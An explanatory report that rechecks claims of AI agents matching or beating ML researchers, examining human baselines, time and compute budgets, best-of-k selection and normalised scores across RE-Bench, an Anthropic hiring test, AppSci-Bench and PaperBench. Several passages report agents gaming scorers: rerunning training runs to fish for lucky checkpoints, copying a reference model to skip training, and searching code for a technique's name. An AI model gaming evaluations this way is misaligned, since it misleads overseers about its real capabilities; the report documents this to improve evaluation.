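# Claims that AI agents match or beat machine-learning researchers, rechecked against their human baselines

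## What is compared when an AI agent is said to beat ML researchers

Machine-learning (ML) research is the search for better ways to build, train and test AI models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits it into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code and gathering the data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. Since 2024, benchmark authors and AI companies have reported AI systems that match or beat human researchers at parts of this work. These systems are agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a code editor, a terminal and GPUs (the chips on which AI models train).

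Each report compares the agent's result with a human result, called the human baseline. A baseliner is a person whose attempt at the task supplies that baseline. The humans vary widely between reports. Some were experts recruited by the benchmark's authors, as in RE-Bench, or job applicants, as in a hiring test at the AI company Anthropic. Others were entrants in competitions on the website Kaggle, holders of public speed records, authors of published papers, or a company's own staff.

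### Why the claims matter

AI companies are trying to automate this work. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) puts building an automated AI researcher under the first of the company's three main goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for automated research. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, to roughly double its earlier pace, for reasons that probably involve automation. The first condition is also a comparison with a human baseline, and it is far more demanding than any benchmark because the models would have to do the whole job of an entire research staff.

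The worry behind such thresholds is how fast automated research could move. Chan and colleagues argue that it could lead to dangerous capabilities sooner and produce more experiments and code than people can review, but could also free researchers' time for oversight and provide better oversight tools.

Forecasts use the same measurements. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well a model designs experiments and reads their results, measured how fast models are improving relative to human experts. Putting that growth rate into an existing forecasting model moved its median date for artificial superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation and note that a different set of human experts as the baseline could have changed the growth rate.

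The benchmarks cover much less than the full job of an ML researcher. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks at a frontier AI company, in six categories, including monitoring training runs for problems and maintaining large computing clusters. A rising benchmark score is relevant to only some of these tasks. Most tests also require an answer that a program can check, which excludes open-ended research, as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out. Jaffe and Sherburn also distinguish implementation (writing code, debugging, running experiments) from research taste (deciding which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, and what to conclude). An agent could beat a good researcher at implementation and still be poor at choosing what to implement.

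### What reviewers found wrong with human baselines

*Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examined 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which agents run. These evaluations cover a much wider field than ML research. Drawing on measurement theory and on the practice of psychology, economics and political science, *Position* concluded that most of the comparisons are not very trustworthy. According to its lay summary, many studies test too few humans, and many have the humans and the models doing different tasks "under the hood". Recruiting more people can fix the noise that comes from a small sample, but not a mismatch between tasks.

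Their checklist covers how evaluators design, carry out and report a baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns much of the same advice into a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and says that many of its considerations carry over to AI self-improvement. Under this standard, a report with a human baseline has to give the number of people, their qualifications, how the evaluators found them, and their scores with a measure of uncertainty. It also has to disclose any important difference between the human test and the AI test, and state the time allowed, the resources available and what motivated people to do well.

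Few benchmark reports state how much time the humans were given. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for models that answer questions about images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the humans.

Rechecking a claim that an AI agent matches or beats ML researchers mostly means checking five things: who the human baseliners were, how much time and computing power each side had, what incentives the humans had, which tools each side could use, and how the evaluators computed and selected the scores.

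### Who the baseliners were

McCaslin and colleagues warn that "expert" can include people whose expertise has little bearing on the task. This can easily happen in ML, where someone with a doctorate in computer vision may never have tuned the low-level code that makes a language model train quickly. A baseliner working outside their field is easier to beat, so this flaw usually favours the agent. A small sample adds error that can go either way, because one person's unusual result may be a third of the data.

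*TasteVal* has one of the more careful human baselines. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people for eight tasks, all with research experience directly related to their task, and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The baseline for each task was the best human attempt.

A human baseline can also be too high for the claim it is used to support. A world record or a competition's winning entry is the best result from a large field, so an agent that falls short of it may still have done better than nearly everyone who tried. Such a comparison is biased against the agent, and a loss doesn't prove that agents are worse than researchers.

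### How much time and computing each side had

A budget is the limit on the hours, computing power or money that an attempt may use. Two attempts with equal budgets in one of these usually have unequal budgets in another.

Short time limits tend to favour the agent. A person may spend the first hour reading the instructions and learning unfamiliar code, while an agent does both in minutes. An agent's win under a two-hour limit is therefore weak evidence that it would win over two weeks.

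Human attempts usually cost more than agent attempts. The essay *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual ML engineering problems. A human would probably need a few hours for each, or hundreds of dollars of labour, while agents spend a few dollars at most. In *TasteVal*, humans and agents had the same limits of 40 hours of use on one high-end GPU and 120 hours of elapsed time, but an average run cost $9,123 for a human and $282 for the best-performing agent. The GPU limit also excluded the computing the model itself used while thinking. Whether the two sides competed on equal terms depends on which resource is scarce.

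Eight GPUs running for one day and one GPU running for eight days use the same number of GPU-hours, but they are not equivalent. As Jaffe and Sherburn observe, extra days let a researcher plan the next experiment around what the last one showed, whereas extra GPUs only let them try more things at once.

### What incentives the humans had

Bored people in a human baseline score low, which makes the agent look better by comparison. McCaslin and colleagues make the same point about risk assessment, where a baseline from people who had too little time or reason to try makes a model look more dangerous than it is. As an example of good practice, they describe a hypothetical study that pays participants $200 an hour, adds bonuses for high scores and asks them afterwards how hard they tried.

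*ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, pays baseliners when they complete each challenge and tells them that the amount doesn't depend on how long they took. They therefore have no reason to lie about their hours, but also little reason to improve an answer that is already acceptable. Job applicants and competition entrants have more at stake, while a researcher writing a paper may have stopped once the result was good enough to publish.

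When the human baseline is a time rather than a score, incentives can bias the comparison against the agent. METR, an independent evaluator, rates AI systems by how long skilled humans take to do the tasks the systems complete. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, METR's baseliners could drop tasks they were stuck on, most of them in effect had to stop at eight hours, and METR averaged only the successful runs. This average leaves out people who would have finished slowly, so humans look faster than they are and the tasks an agent completes look shorter.

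### Which tools each side could use

The agent gets its tools from its scaffold, the software around the model that also provides memory and a working procedure. If the evaluators spent weeks tuning the scaffold on the test tasks, the agent had help that no baseliner received. If the scaffold is crude, the result understates what the model can do.

It is difficult to decide how much AI assistance the human participants should be allowed. *ABC-Bench* forbids it unless a challenge's instructions allow it, and asks freelancers hired through Upwork to turn on screen capture so that the organisers can check that they complied. Jaffe and Sherburn barred their experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, but gave humans and models the same AI coder to run the experiments.

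A ban on AI tools makes sense for a claim about unaided humans, but it is a problem when the headline claim is about "researchers", who now work with these tools. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 47% of software developers used AI tools daily. A ban therefore makes the human baseline weaker than a working researcher, which favours the agent. A baseline from before good assistants existed also favours the agent. An unenforced ban has the opposite effect, since part of the "human" score may be an AI system's work.

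### How the evaluators computed and selected the scores

Benchmarks with many tasks have to put error rates, running times and accuracies on one scale. The usual device is the normalised score, which sets the starting solution at 0 and a chosen reference solution at 1:

normalised score = (result − starting solution) / (reference solution − starting solution)

The reference may be an expert's solution or the state of the art, meaning the best published result for the task. Performance gap recovered (PGR) applies the same formula to methods for training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. It sets the weak teacher's performance at 0 and the strong model's performance after full supervision at 1, so a method's PGR is the share of that gap it closes.

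Normalised scores can show who is ahead on a task, but they do not support claims such as "three times better", because the ratio depends on which starting solution is scored as 0. Suppose an agent scores 0.3 and a human 0.1, a ratio of three. If the starting solution had been half a unit lower on the same scale, the agent would be 0.8 above it and the human 0.6, and the ratio would be 1.33 for the same work. If it had been at 0.09, the ratio would be 21. The closer the starting solution is to the human's score, the more impressive the agent looks, so a ratio between two low scores deserves particular suspicion. Averages over several tasks also depend on the choice of starting solution, since a task with a narrow gap between start and reference counts for more, and this can change who leads overall.

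The check also has to cover how the reported score was selected. A best-of-k score is the highest score among k attempts. If an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a task, the chance that 16 independent attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, so it succeeds at least once about 81% of the time. A human with the same 10% chance and only one attempt succeeds 10% of the time. Their skill is equal, so the gap comes entirely from the number of attempts. The 81% may still fairly describe what the agent can deliver, if 16 attempts cost little and somebody can tell which one worked.

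The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the 10% success rate applies to each task. An agent that always solves one task in ten and never solves the others gains nothing from more attempts. When scores are continuous, picking the best run also selects for luck. If sixteen runs of one unchanged method differ only by normally distributed noise, the best will on average score about 1.8 standard deviations above their true mean. Best-of-k can also favour the humans. *TasteVal* compares the best of at least two human attempts with the average of the model's six.

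Score gaming, also called reward hacking, is raising the measured score without doing what the task is meant to test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that reran near-identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better, which is an undeclared form of best-of-k. One agent, Fable 5, described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Gaming inflates the agent's score unless someone checks for it. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor read the transcripts and logs of every run, confirmed its findings by hand and threw out the offending submissions.

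Contamination is the presence of a task's solution, or a similar one, in a model's training data or in sources it can reach during the test. It also favours the agent, which may recall an answer that the humans had to find. Owen and Bye asked agents to match the gains of a recent training technique without having seen the paper describing it. Some newer models had probably been trained on the paper, and one searched the starting code for the technique's abbreviation.

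### The four verdicts

A flaw in a comparison weakens a claim only if it favours that claim. If an agent beats experts on a fraction of their budget, the unequal budget makes the win more convincing. Likewise, a claim that agents fall short is weaker if the agent had too few resources or had to match a record-holder's result.

- Holds as stated: the comparison supports the claim in its authors' own words, and any remaining flaws are too small to overturn it or tilt against it.
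- Holds if narrowed: the result is sound, but for fewer tasks, a shorter time limit, less expert humans or a different measure than the wording suggests. The claim survives once its wording names those conditions.
- Fails: the result disappears after correction for a flaw, or the evidence contradicts the claim, or the two sides did such different things that no reasonable narrowing rescues it.
- Undecided: a fact that could reverse the result is missing, such as the number of attempts or the humans' time limit, or the uncertainty is too wide to tell who is ahead.

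## Timed trials against recruited experts and job applicants

The most direct way to compare an agent with a researcher is to give both the same task and deadline. Evaluators have run such trials with recruited professionals and job applicants. The results depend heavily on the length of the deadline.

### RE-Bench and its eight-hour baseline

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, was the first prominent trial of this kind. Its seven ML engineering tasks each take a person several hours. One task is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further on new data). Scores are normalised so that a human-written reference solution gets 1.

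METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that human baseliners had a fixed eight hours per task and were told to get the highest score they could. They came from METR's general pool of professionals skilled in software engineering, ML or cybersecurity. They could use AI tools, so their scores may be higher than unaided people would have reached.

This is a fairly good baseline. The participants had relevant skills, a full working day, a reason to keep improving their answer, and the tools available at the time. The baseline's main weakness is that the pool was broad, and top engineers at AI companies would probably have done better.

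In RE-Bench's best-known result, as Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) summarise it in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, agents of 2024 and 2025 did better than human experts on short time budgets and worse on long ones. *PaperBench* (2025) found the same pattern in paper replication, where humans overtook OpenAI's o1 after 24 hours. According to *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), RE-Bench also showed that the best number of independent attempts within a budget depended on the agent.

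The claim that agents beat experts over short periods and lose over long ones holds if limited to the agents tested and to tasks that a program can score, but it is out of date as a description of agents in general.

### Newer models on RE-Bench

Gusev and Bernal Neira found no later results on RE-Bench, but METR and Google DeepMind have both run newer models on it.

METR includes RE-Bench in the tasks behind its time-based ratings of AI systems, for which it turns each score into a pass or a fail. The pass mark is the average score of the baseliners who spent between seven and nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives each model's pass rate from METR's public run logs:

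| Model | Share of runs that passed |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3% |
| o3 | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

Opus 4.6 therefore reached the average professional's eight-hour score in nearly every run, so the average professional no longer leads at eight hours on these tasks. A model could pass every time and still score below the best baseliner, because passing only requires matching the average score. Pass rates also don't rise with every release. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 25% of the time, less often than GPT-5.

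Agents may score well by gaming the scorer. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports that METR found gaming in almost 100% of runs on the fine-tuning task. The scorer measures how long the script runs and compares the resulting model with a reference copy, so an agent can copy the reference and skip the training. METR has since removed 15 tasks from its wider collection and updated 53, generally because a task was confusing, easy to game or wrongly scored (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

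Gaming could explain the 97% pass rate only if it occurred on several tasks. If METR ran each of the seven tasks equally often, dropping the fine-tuning task alone would leave the rate at about 97% or higher. The claim that agents now match experts on RE-Bench holds if narrowed to Opus 4.6 and to the average baseliner's result after about eight hours.

Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench to check whether its models are close to automating AI research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) sets out the method:

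- It leaves out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access.
- The agent gets 16 attempts of two hours at each task, which Google DeepMind counts as a budget of 32 hours.
- The evaluators make 24 runs, repeatedly draw samples of 16 from them, and take the highest score in each sample.
- On the scaling-law task, where the agent can't see its own score and so couldn't pick its best attempt, they average the scores instead.
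- The human results come from the original study.

By this method, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports an average of 1.27 for the newer model in its Deep Think mode, which does more reasoning before answering. Both averages are higher than the human-written reference solution's score.

Most of these numbers are best-of-16 scores, which makes a large difference. Gemini 3 Pro passed METR's mark in only 35% of single runs, yet its best attempts averaged slightly above the reference. The two tests also use different tasks and human comparisons, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole gap. The equivalent human result for the same 32 hours would be the best of four eight-hour attempts, rather than the reference solution or the average baseliner's score.

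The fine-tuning task also shows how a normalised score can mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution takes 94. Google DeepMind describes this as double the human-normalised baseline score. The new script does run twice as fast as the reference, but the usual formula gives (300 − 47) / (300 − 94), or 1.23, when applied to the seconds, and 1.60 when applied to the logarithms of the times. Google DeepMind describes reading transcripts for shortcuts in its cybersecurity tests but describes no such check for RE-Bench, even though METR found a lot of gaming on this fine-tuning task.

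The claim that Gemini 3.1 Pro exceeds the human standard on RE-Bench holds if narrowed to the best of 16 short attempts, five tasks and one reference solution. Google DeepMind draws no larger conclusion. Although the model beat the reference solution by a quarter, Google DeepMind placed it below its alert threshold. That threshold is meant to give warning before a model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

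### Anthropic's hiring test

Anthropic gives a difficult take-home test to applicants for performance engineering jobs, which involve making programs run faster on AI chips. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* that the model "scored higher than any human candidate ever" within the test's two-hour limit.

The designer of the test later gave a much fuller account. Hume, in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, explains that candidates speed up a program on a simulated chip. The chip resembles Google's TPUs, which are chips built for AI, and has several features that a fast program has to exploit:

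- Several units can work in the same clock cycle, if the programmer packs their instructions together.
- Vector instructions apply one operation to many numbers at once.
- The programmer has to manage a small working memory by hand.

The program sends many inputs down a branching tree. Candidates start from a version that does everything one step at a time, and their score is the number of clock cycles the finished program needs, so a lower score is better.

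More than 1,000 candidates have completed the test since early 2024, and Anthropic has hired dozens of them. The chance of a job gave candidates a strong reason to try hard, and many worked past the time limit because they were enjoying themselves. But they were not a sample of ML researchers. Hume avoided a deep-learning problem because most performance engineers had not worked on deep learning. Some of the strongest hires came straight from an undergraduate degree.

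Candidates could also use AI, although Anthropic generally asks them not to on take-home tests. By the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than half the candidates would have done better by giving the model the whole task. In May 2025, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 beat almost all human solutions within the time limit, which was then four hours.

Hume then wrote a second version. He found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and made that the new starting point. He also added new features to the chip, removed a part that Claude had already solved, and cut the time limit from four hours to two. He shortened the limit only because candidates had trouble finding four free hours, which delayed hiring by weeks.

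The cut to two hours made the test much harder for people than it may appear, because candidates typically spend half of that time reading and understanding the problem. That leaves about one hour to optimise.

### What the launch claim rests on

Hume first watched Opus 4.5 work on the second version in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The model reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded, as most humans do, that the chip's memory speed ruled out further gains. Hume then told it what cycle count was possible. It found a trick that got around the limit, and after two hours its score matched the best human score in that time.

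That hint is a serious flaw in the casual session because the model had already stopped before receiving it. A competitor who knows that a much better answer exists has reason to keep looking, and no candidate is described as getting the same help.

The launch claim comes from a different set-up. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it used parallel test-time compute, which makes several attempts and selects among them. The two-hour limit therefore applied to elapsed time, and the attempts may have taken many times longer in total. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it ran or what they cost.

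Selecting the best of several attempts is less of a problem here than in many benchmarks. The simulator reports the cycle count, so an agent can tell which of its programs is fastest without help from a grader, and that program stays fastest when rerun. A candidate can also keep the best of several versions, but can't work on all of them at once.

The two-hour human record comes from only some of the roughly 1,000 candidates who, according to Hume, took the test over about a year and a half from early 2024. The two-hour version only appeared after May 2025, so most candidates must have taken the four-hour version, which had different starter code and a different chip. Anthropic hasn't published how many people took the two-hour version in the months before the launch.

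The person with the best two-hour score had used Claude 4 heavily and steered it. This strengthens the claim, because Opus 4.5 was compared with a skilled person working with an earlier Claude model, which is a harder baseline to beat than a person working alone.

A narrower version of the launch claim holds. Using several parallel attempts, Opus 4.5 produced a faster program in two hours than any applicant had on the second version of the test. This is strong evidence about short optimisation problems with a visible score, but much weaker evidence about engineering in general. Anthropic notes that the test leaves out collaboration, communication and instincts that take years to develop.

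### What happens without the two-hour limit

Anthropic has released the test as an open challenge, along with its own models' cycle counts. The released version starts from the slow program but uses the second version's chip, so the counts can be compared with those from the two-hour test.

| Who or what | Working time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, test-time compute harness | Many hours | 2164 |
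| Claude Opus 4.5, casual Claude Code session | About 2 hours | 1790 |
| Best human within the limit | 2 hours | About 1790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, harness | 2 hours | 1579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, harness | Many more than 2 hours | 1548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, harness | 11.5 hours | 1487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved harness | Many hours | 1363 |
| Fastest human solution ever submitted | No limit | Undisclosed, but lower than Claude's best |

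The harness, a scaffold that uses extra computing power on the problem, took Opus 4.5 from a tie with the best human to a lead of about 12% in two hours. Another nine and a half hours cut the count by only 6% more. A better harness then cut it by a further 8% with the same model, so the earlier results understated what Opus 4.5 could do.

Even so, Hume reports that the fastest human solution "substantially exceeds" anything Claude had achieved. The strongest submissions made without a time limit included small but complete compilers that generate the optimised code automatically. A compiler takes a long time to build before it improves the result, so a two-hour limit discourages writing one.

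This conflicts with the launch footnote, where Anthropic wrote that without a time limit Opus 4.5 "matched the best-ever human candidate". The footnote was probably comparing a model without a time limit to a human who had one, since the casual session also matched the best two-hour human result. Hume's account contradicts the footnote if it means that the model matches people when both have unlimited time.

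Hume claims that human experts keep an advantage when they have long enough. This is true of the single best human against the Claude models he tested. A record from such a large field doesn't show that a typical performance engineer would beat Opus 4.5 in a week. The record also lacks a cycle count and a number of hours, so nobody can tell how long "long enough" is. The claim is undecided for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

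Hume also found that the choice of problem can matter as much as the time limit. His first idea for a replacement was a data-rearrangement problem based on one of his harder optimisations at Anthropic. Opus 4.5 solved it, partly by a method he had not thought of. He suspects the model had an advantage because its training data contained plenty of material on similar problems, which engineers on many platforms have struggled with.

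Hume then turned to puzzles with a tiny, very unusual instruction set. Opus 4.5 failed the first one he tried, and colleagues who knew the problem less well than he did could still outperform it. Opus 4.5 therefore did not beat people at every short optimisation task, but the puzzles can't show how common the exceptions are, because Hume was looking for problems that Claude would fail.

### AppSci-Bench: people with the same model

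On the hiring test, the best human had an older model as an assistant. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gave people the same model they were competing against.

The benchmark covers applied work more than research. The task is to build an AI system for a business, such as a system that checks invoices or answers bank customers. The builder questions a simulated business user, explores the company's data and tools, then writes and tests the system. The benchmark then scores the system on cases the builder has not seen.

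Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, and neither had written it. They had a soft limit of four hours and could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. The agent was also Opus 4.8, in a scaffold made for the benchmark, with a limit of three hours. Its score is the average of three successful builds.

| System to build | Stronger human | Weaker human | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
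| Records of customer calls | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Presentation slides | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Questions about customer data | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The agent trailed the stronger human on six of the seven tasks. The average score across all seven was 0.66 for the stronger humans, 0.54 for the agent and 0.49 for the weaker humans.

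Comparing the better of two people with an agent's average favours the people. Averaging both human attempts gives 0.58 and shrinks their lead to 0.04. Nearly all of the remaining lead comes from invoice checks and compliance review. On invoice checks, the agent's builds varied widely (0.72 ± 0.38), which would fit two nearly perfect builds and one very bad one.

Two other choices affect the comparison in opposite ways. Counting only successful builds favors the agent, because it leaves out the builds that delivered nothing. The scaffold probably hurts the agent, which didn't have Claude Code as the humans did. When Srivastava and colleagues tested the newer Opus 5, it scored 59% in Claude Code and 45% in their own scaffold with the same self-improvement instructions. These percentages are based on the lowest score over three builds, a stricter measure than the one in the table.

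The trial still gives evidence of what a person adds to a model. People drew out 83% of the requirements that the simulated user held back, against 59% for Opus 4.8 alone and 65% for Opus 5, the best of the models. Builds tended to score higher when more requirements had been uncovered, although the link was modest. Asking a customer the right questions is a plausible source of the human lead, and neither RE-Bench nor the hiring test measures that skill.

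The claim that the agent trailed the stronger human on most tasks holds for Opus 4.8 in this scaffold. Whether agents in general are worse than applied scientists at this work is undecided, because with two people per task, a different pair could change the order on most tasks, and because Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 on the benchmark as a whole.

### What a short clock measures

*VeriWeb* (2025), an extreme case from outside ML research, tests agents on questions that need long web searches. People can clearly do these tasks, since human annotators wrote the correct answers. But when the evaluators gave people 12 minutes per task, roughly what agents take, they completed none, so the trial would show agents ahead of humans.

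If a person needs an hour to understand a problem, that hour is half of a two-hour hiring test, an eighth of RE-Bench's eight hours and a fortieth of a working week. When an agent beats people under a short time limit, it therefore wins partly because it reads and understands the problem faster.

Short time limits can hurt agents too. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write practice tasks for training another model, and the tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard for it. The model Kimi K3 scored 0.18 with 45 minutes and 0.54 with 180 minutes. The gain came mostly from getting the difficulty right, which an agent can only learn by running the other model on a draft and adjusting. Much ML research also requires waiting for experiments to run. Reading and thinking faster doesn't shorten an hour-long experiment, so a short time limit takes away much of the agent's advantage on such tasks.

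Whether an agent benefits from a longer time limit also depends on the model. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 worked longer when its instructions allowed more time, but GLM-5.3 worked no longer with a 16-hour limit than with an eight-hour one. Across the benchmark, agents finished with more than a tenth of their time unused in 59% of trials. An agent that stops early will lose a long contest for a reason that has little to do with skill. Evaluators can partly fix this by restarting the agent.

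Google DeepMind filled 32 hours with 16 two-hour attempts, which may understate what recent agents could do with 32 uninterrupted hours. In *OWE-Bench*, one full-length run outscored the better of two half-length runs. The gap was small, at 0.033 after correcting for grading noise, but it suggests that recent agents build on their earlier work.

### Are speed and low cost real advantages?

Reading quickly is part of being good at the job when work is urgent. An employer who needs a faster program by this afternoon doesn't care that a person could have written an even faster one by Friday. Speed also matters in the large amount of research engineering that consists of short, separate jobs. If an agent does these as well as a person in a fraction of the time, its result is better for the employer.

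A speed advantage means much less when the agent's answers are wrong. In *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step research tasks, experts with doctorates took 39 hours to finish the set, while models took between 7 and 26 hours but were far less successful. Their speed would be valuable if somebody could easily tell the good answers from the bad ones and rerun the failures. The simulator makes this possible on the hiring test, but in open-ended research, checking an answer can take an expert longer than the agent took to produce it.

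The launch claim for Opus 4.5 includes no price, so it supports a claim about speed but not about cost. The low price of a single agent run understates the cost of a result that took 16 attempts or many hours in a harness. The total may still be far below a performance engineer's pay, but confirming that requires the evaluators' accounts.

Speed also changes what a person can contribute. Some of Hume's colleagues suggested keeping the old test and asking candidates to do substantially better than Claude Code does alone. He worried that a person who tried to steer the model would always be catching up on what it had already done, and that the best strategy might be to sit back and watch. He may well be right about a two-hour test. On AppSci-Bench, where people had four hours and could question a customer, the stronger of the two people usually got better results with Opus 4.8 than the model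 got alone.

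## Paper replication against ML doctoral students

In a replication test, a person or an agent gets a published ML paper and must rebuild its experiments from the text, without looking at the original code. This takes a skilled person several days. Unlike in the hiring test, the person or agent can't see a score while working. The main human comparison comes from *PaperBench*, which OpenAI built from 20 papers from ICML 2024.

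### How PaperBench grades a replication

Participants submit their code with a script that runs every experiment. OpenAI copies the submission to a clean machine and runs the script there, so nobody can earn credit by typing in the paper's numbers. A language model then grades the submission against a detailed rubric, which participants never see. OpenAI's engineers wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors.

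The rubric is a tree. It starts from the paper's core contributions and splits them into ever smaller requirements, ending in 8,316 pass-or-fail items across the 20 papers. These come in three types:

- Code items ask whether the source code appears to implement part of the method correctly.
- Execution items ask whether a particular experiment ran when the script ran.
- Result items ask whether the outcome agrees with the paper.

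Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores beneath it, with weights that reflect importance rather than difficulty. A score of 40% may therefore be mostly credit for code, and it doesn't mean that 40% of the paper's findings were replicated.

Grading one submission takes a human expert tens of hours, so OpenAI used its model o3-mini as the grader, at about $66 per submission. OpenAI compared the model's grades with human grades using the F1 score, which penalises both missed passes and wrongly awarded ones and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The model scored 0.83 overall, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. Its score was highest on result items (0.94) and lowest on code items (0.72), where it has to judge whether code is correct without seeing its output.

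### The doctoral students' trial

OpenAI recruited eight people who had or were studying for an ML doctorate at universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. It screened their CVs and gave them a technical test. *PaperBench* doesn't state what they were paid, so their incentives are hard to judge.

Four papers each received three independent attempts, and participants worked on the papers they felt most confident about. They worked part-time for up to four weeks and could use ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot or any other AI assistant. Most attempts used one A10 GPU, as the agents did, and four used a faster A100.

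After a week, OpenAI graded the attempts and let only the best one on each paper continue. One of those attempts ended at 24 hours, which left three papers for the main comparison. On those three, the remaining attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, including hours when experiments ran unattended. OpenAI's o1 agent averaged 26.6% on the same papers after 36 hours.

*PaperBench* also gives a headline figure of 21.0%, but for a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on all 20 papers with a 12-hour limit. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this 21% with the humans' 41%, which makes the gap almost six points wider than in the matched comparison.

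The matched comparison still favours the humans, because it sets their best of three attempts against o1's average. In the published scores for o1's separate 12-hour runs on the three papers, the overall average was 20.0%, while the best run on each paper averaged 25.6%. As a rough correction, adding those 5.6 points to o1's 36-hour result would bring it to about 32%, still nine points behind the humans. The humans' extra 12 hours probably mattered less, since o1 made little progress after the first hour.

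A better scaffold might have helped more. Across all 20 papers, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% when OpenAI stopped it from finishing early and prompted it to work in small steps. The same change lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 16.1%.

The human attempts were also far from complete replications. In 48 hours, the best earned 72.4% on code items, 20.4% on execution items and 8.9% on result items. These participants had mostly written code that looked right, and had matched few of the papers' results.

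The claim that models did not yet outperform the human baseline holds if it is limited to the models tested in early 2025, on three papers, against the best of three human attempts. This comparison doesn't show that a typical doctoral student would have beaten o1.

### DeepCode and the 72% figure

By the end of 2025, a system called DeepCode had reportedly outscored the best human attempts, averaging 75.9% against their 72.4% on the three papers from the human trial (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeepCode*). DeepCode is a scaffold, run here with Claude Sonnet 4.5, that turns a paper into a detailed plan, writes the files one at a time while keeping short summaries of the earlier ones, then runs the code and repairs errors.

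Both figures are far above 41.4% because they count only the code items, not the execution or result items. OpenAI offers this cheaper version of the test as PaperBench Code-Dev and warns that it is less robust. Nobody reruns the submissions. With the same scaffold, o1 scored 24.4% on the full test and 43.4% on the code-only version.

The 72.4% is an original human figure, but it covers only one part of the result, which was 41.4% overall. DeepCode's test therefore used the same papers, code items and grading model, but without the execution requirement.

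DeepCode leads by only 3.5 points in the main text and 4.3 points in an appendix table, which gives an average of 76.7%. The discrepancy appears to be an arithmetic slip, since the individual runs average 76.7% but the per-paper means printed beside them average 75.9%. Li and colleagues report an uncertainty of about four points either way, and the grader is least reliable on these items.

The best-of-three rule again favours the humans. Taking DeepCode's best run on each paper gives it 80.4%, eight points ahead of the humans. But the humans were working towards the full score, so they spent some of their 48 hours running experiments and trying to match results, which the code-only score does not count.

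Contamination could also favour DeepCode. Almost all of the papers' original code is online, and *PaperBench* warns that later models may have learned it in training. Li and colleagues blocked the authors' repositories during the test, but this can't remove anything Sonnet 4.5 had already learned.

The DeepCode paper reports a cost of roughly $9 per paper, a tiny fraction of what 48 hours of a doctoral student's work would cost. It doesn't report how long the agent ran. The result depends heavily on the scaffold. On one of the three papers, Claude Code scored 63% and DeepCode averaged 82% with the same model.

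The claim that DeepCode surpasses doctoral-level experts holds only for code quality on three papers, as judged by a model, and even there its lead is about as large as the uncertainty. The DeepCode paper's broader conclusion, that DeepCode surpasses experts "in reproduction accuracy", is undecided because the grading never checked whether its code reproduced the three papers' results.

OpenAI fit a line relating o1's code-only scores to its full scores. On that line, DeepCode's code-only score of 76.7% would correspond to a full score of about 40%, almost level with the humans. But the correlation was weak (0.48), and o1's scores were much lower than DeepCode's, so we can't tell from this estimate whether DeepCode or the humans did better.

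### Newer agents on the full test

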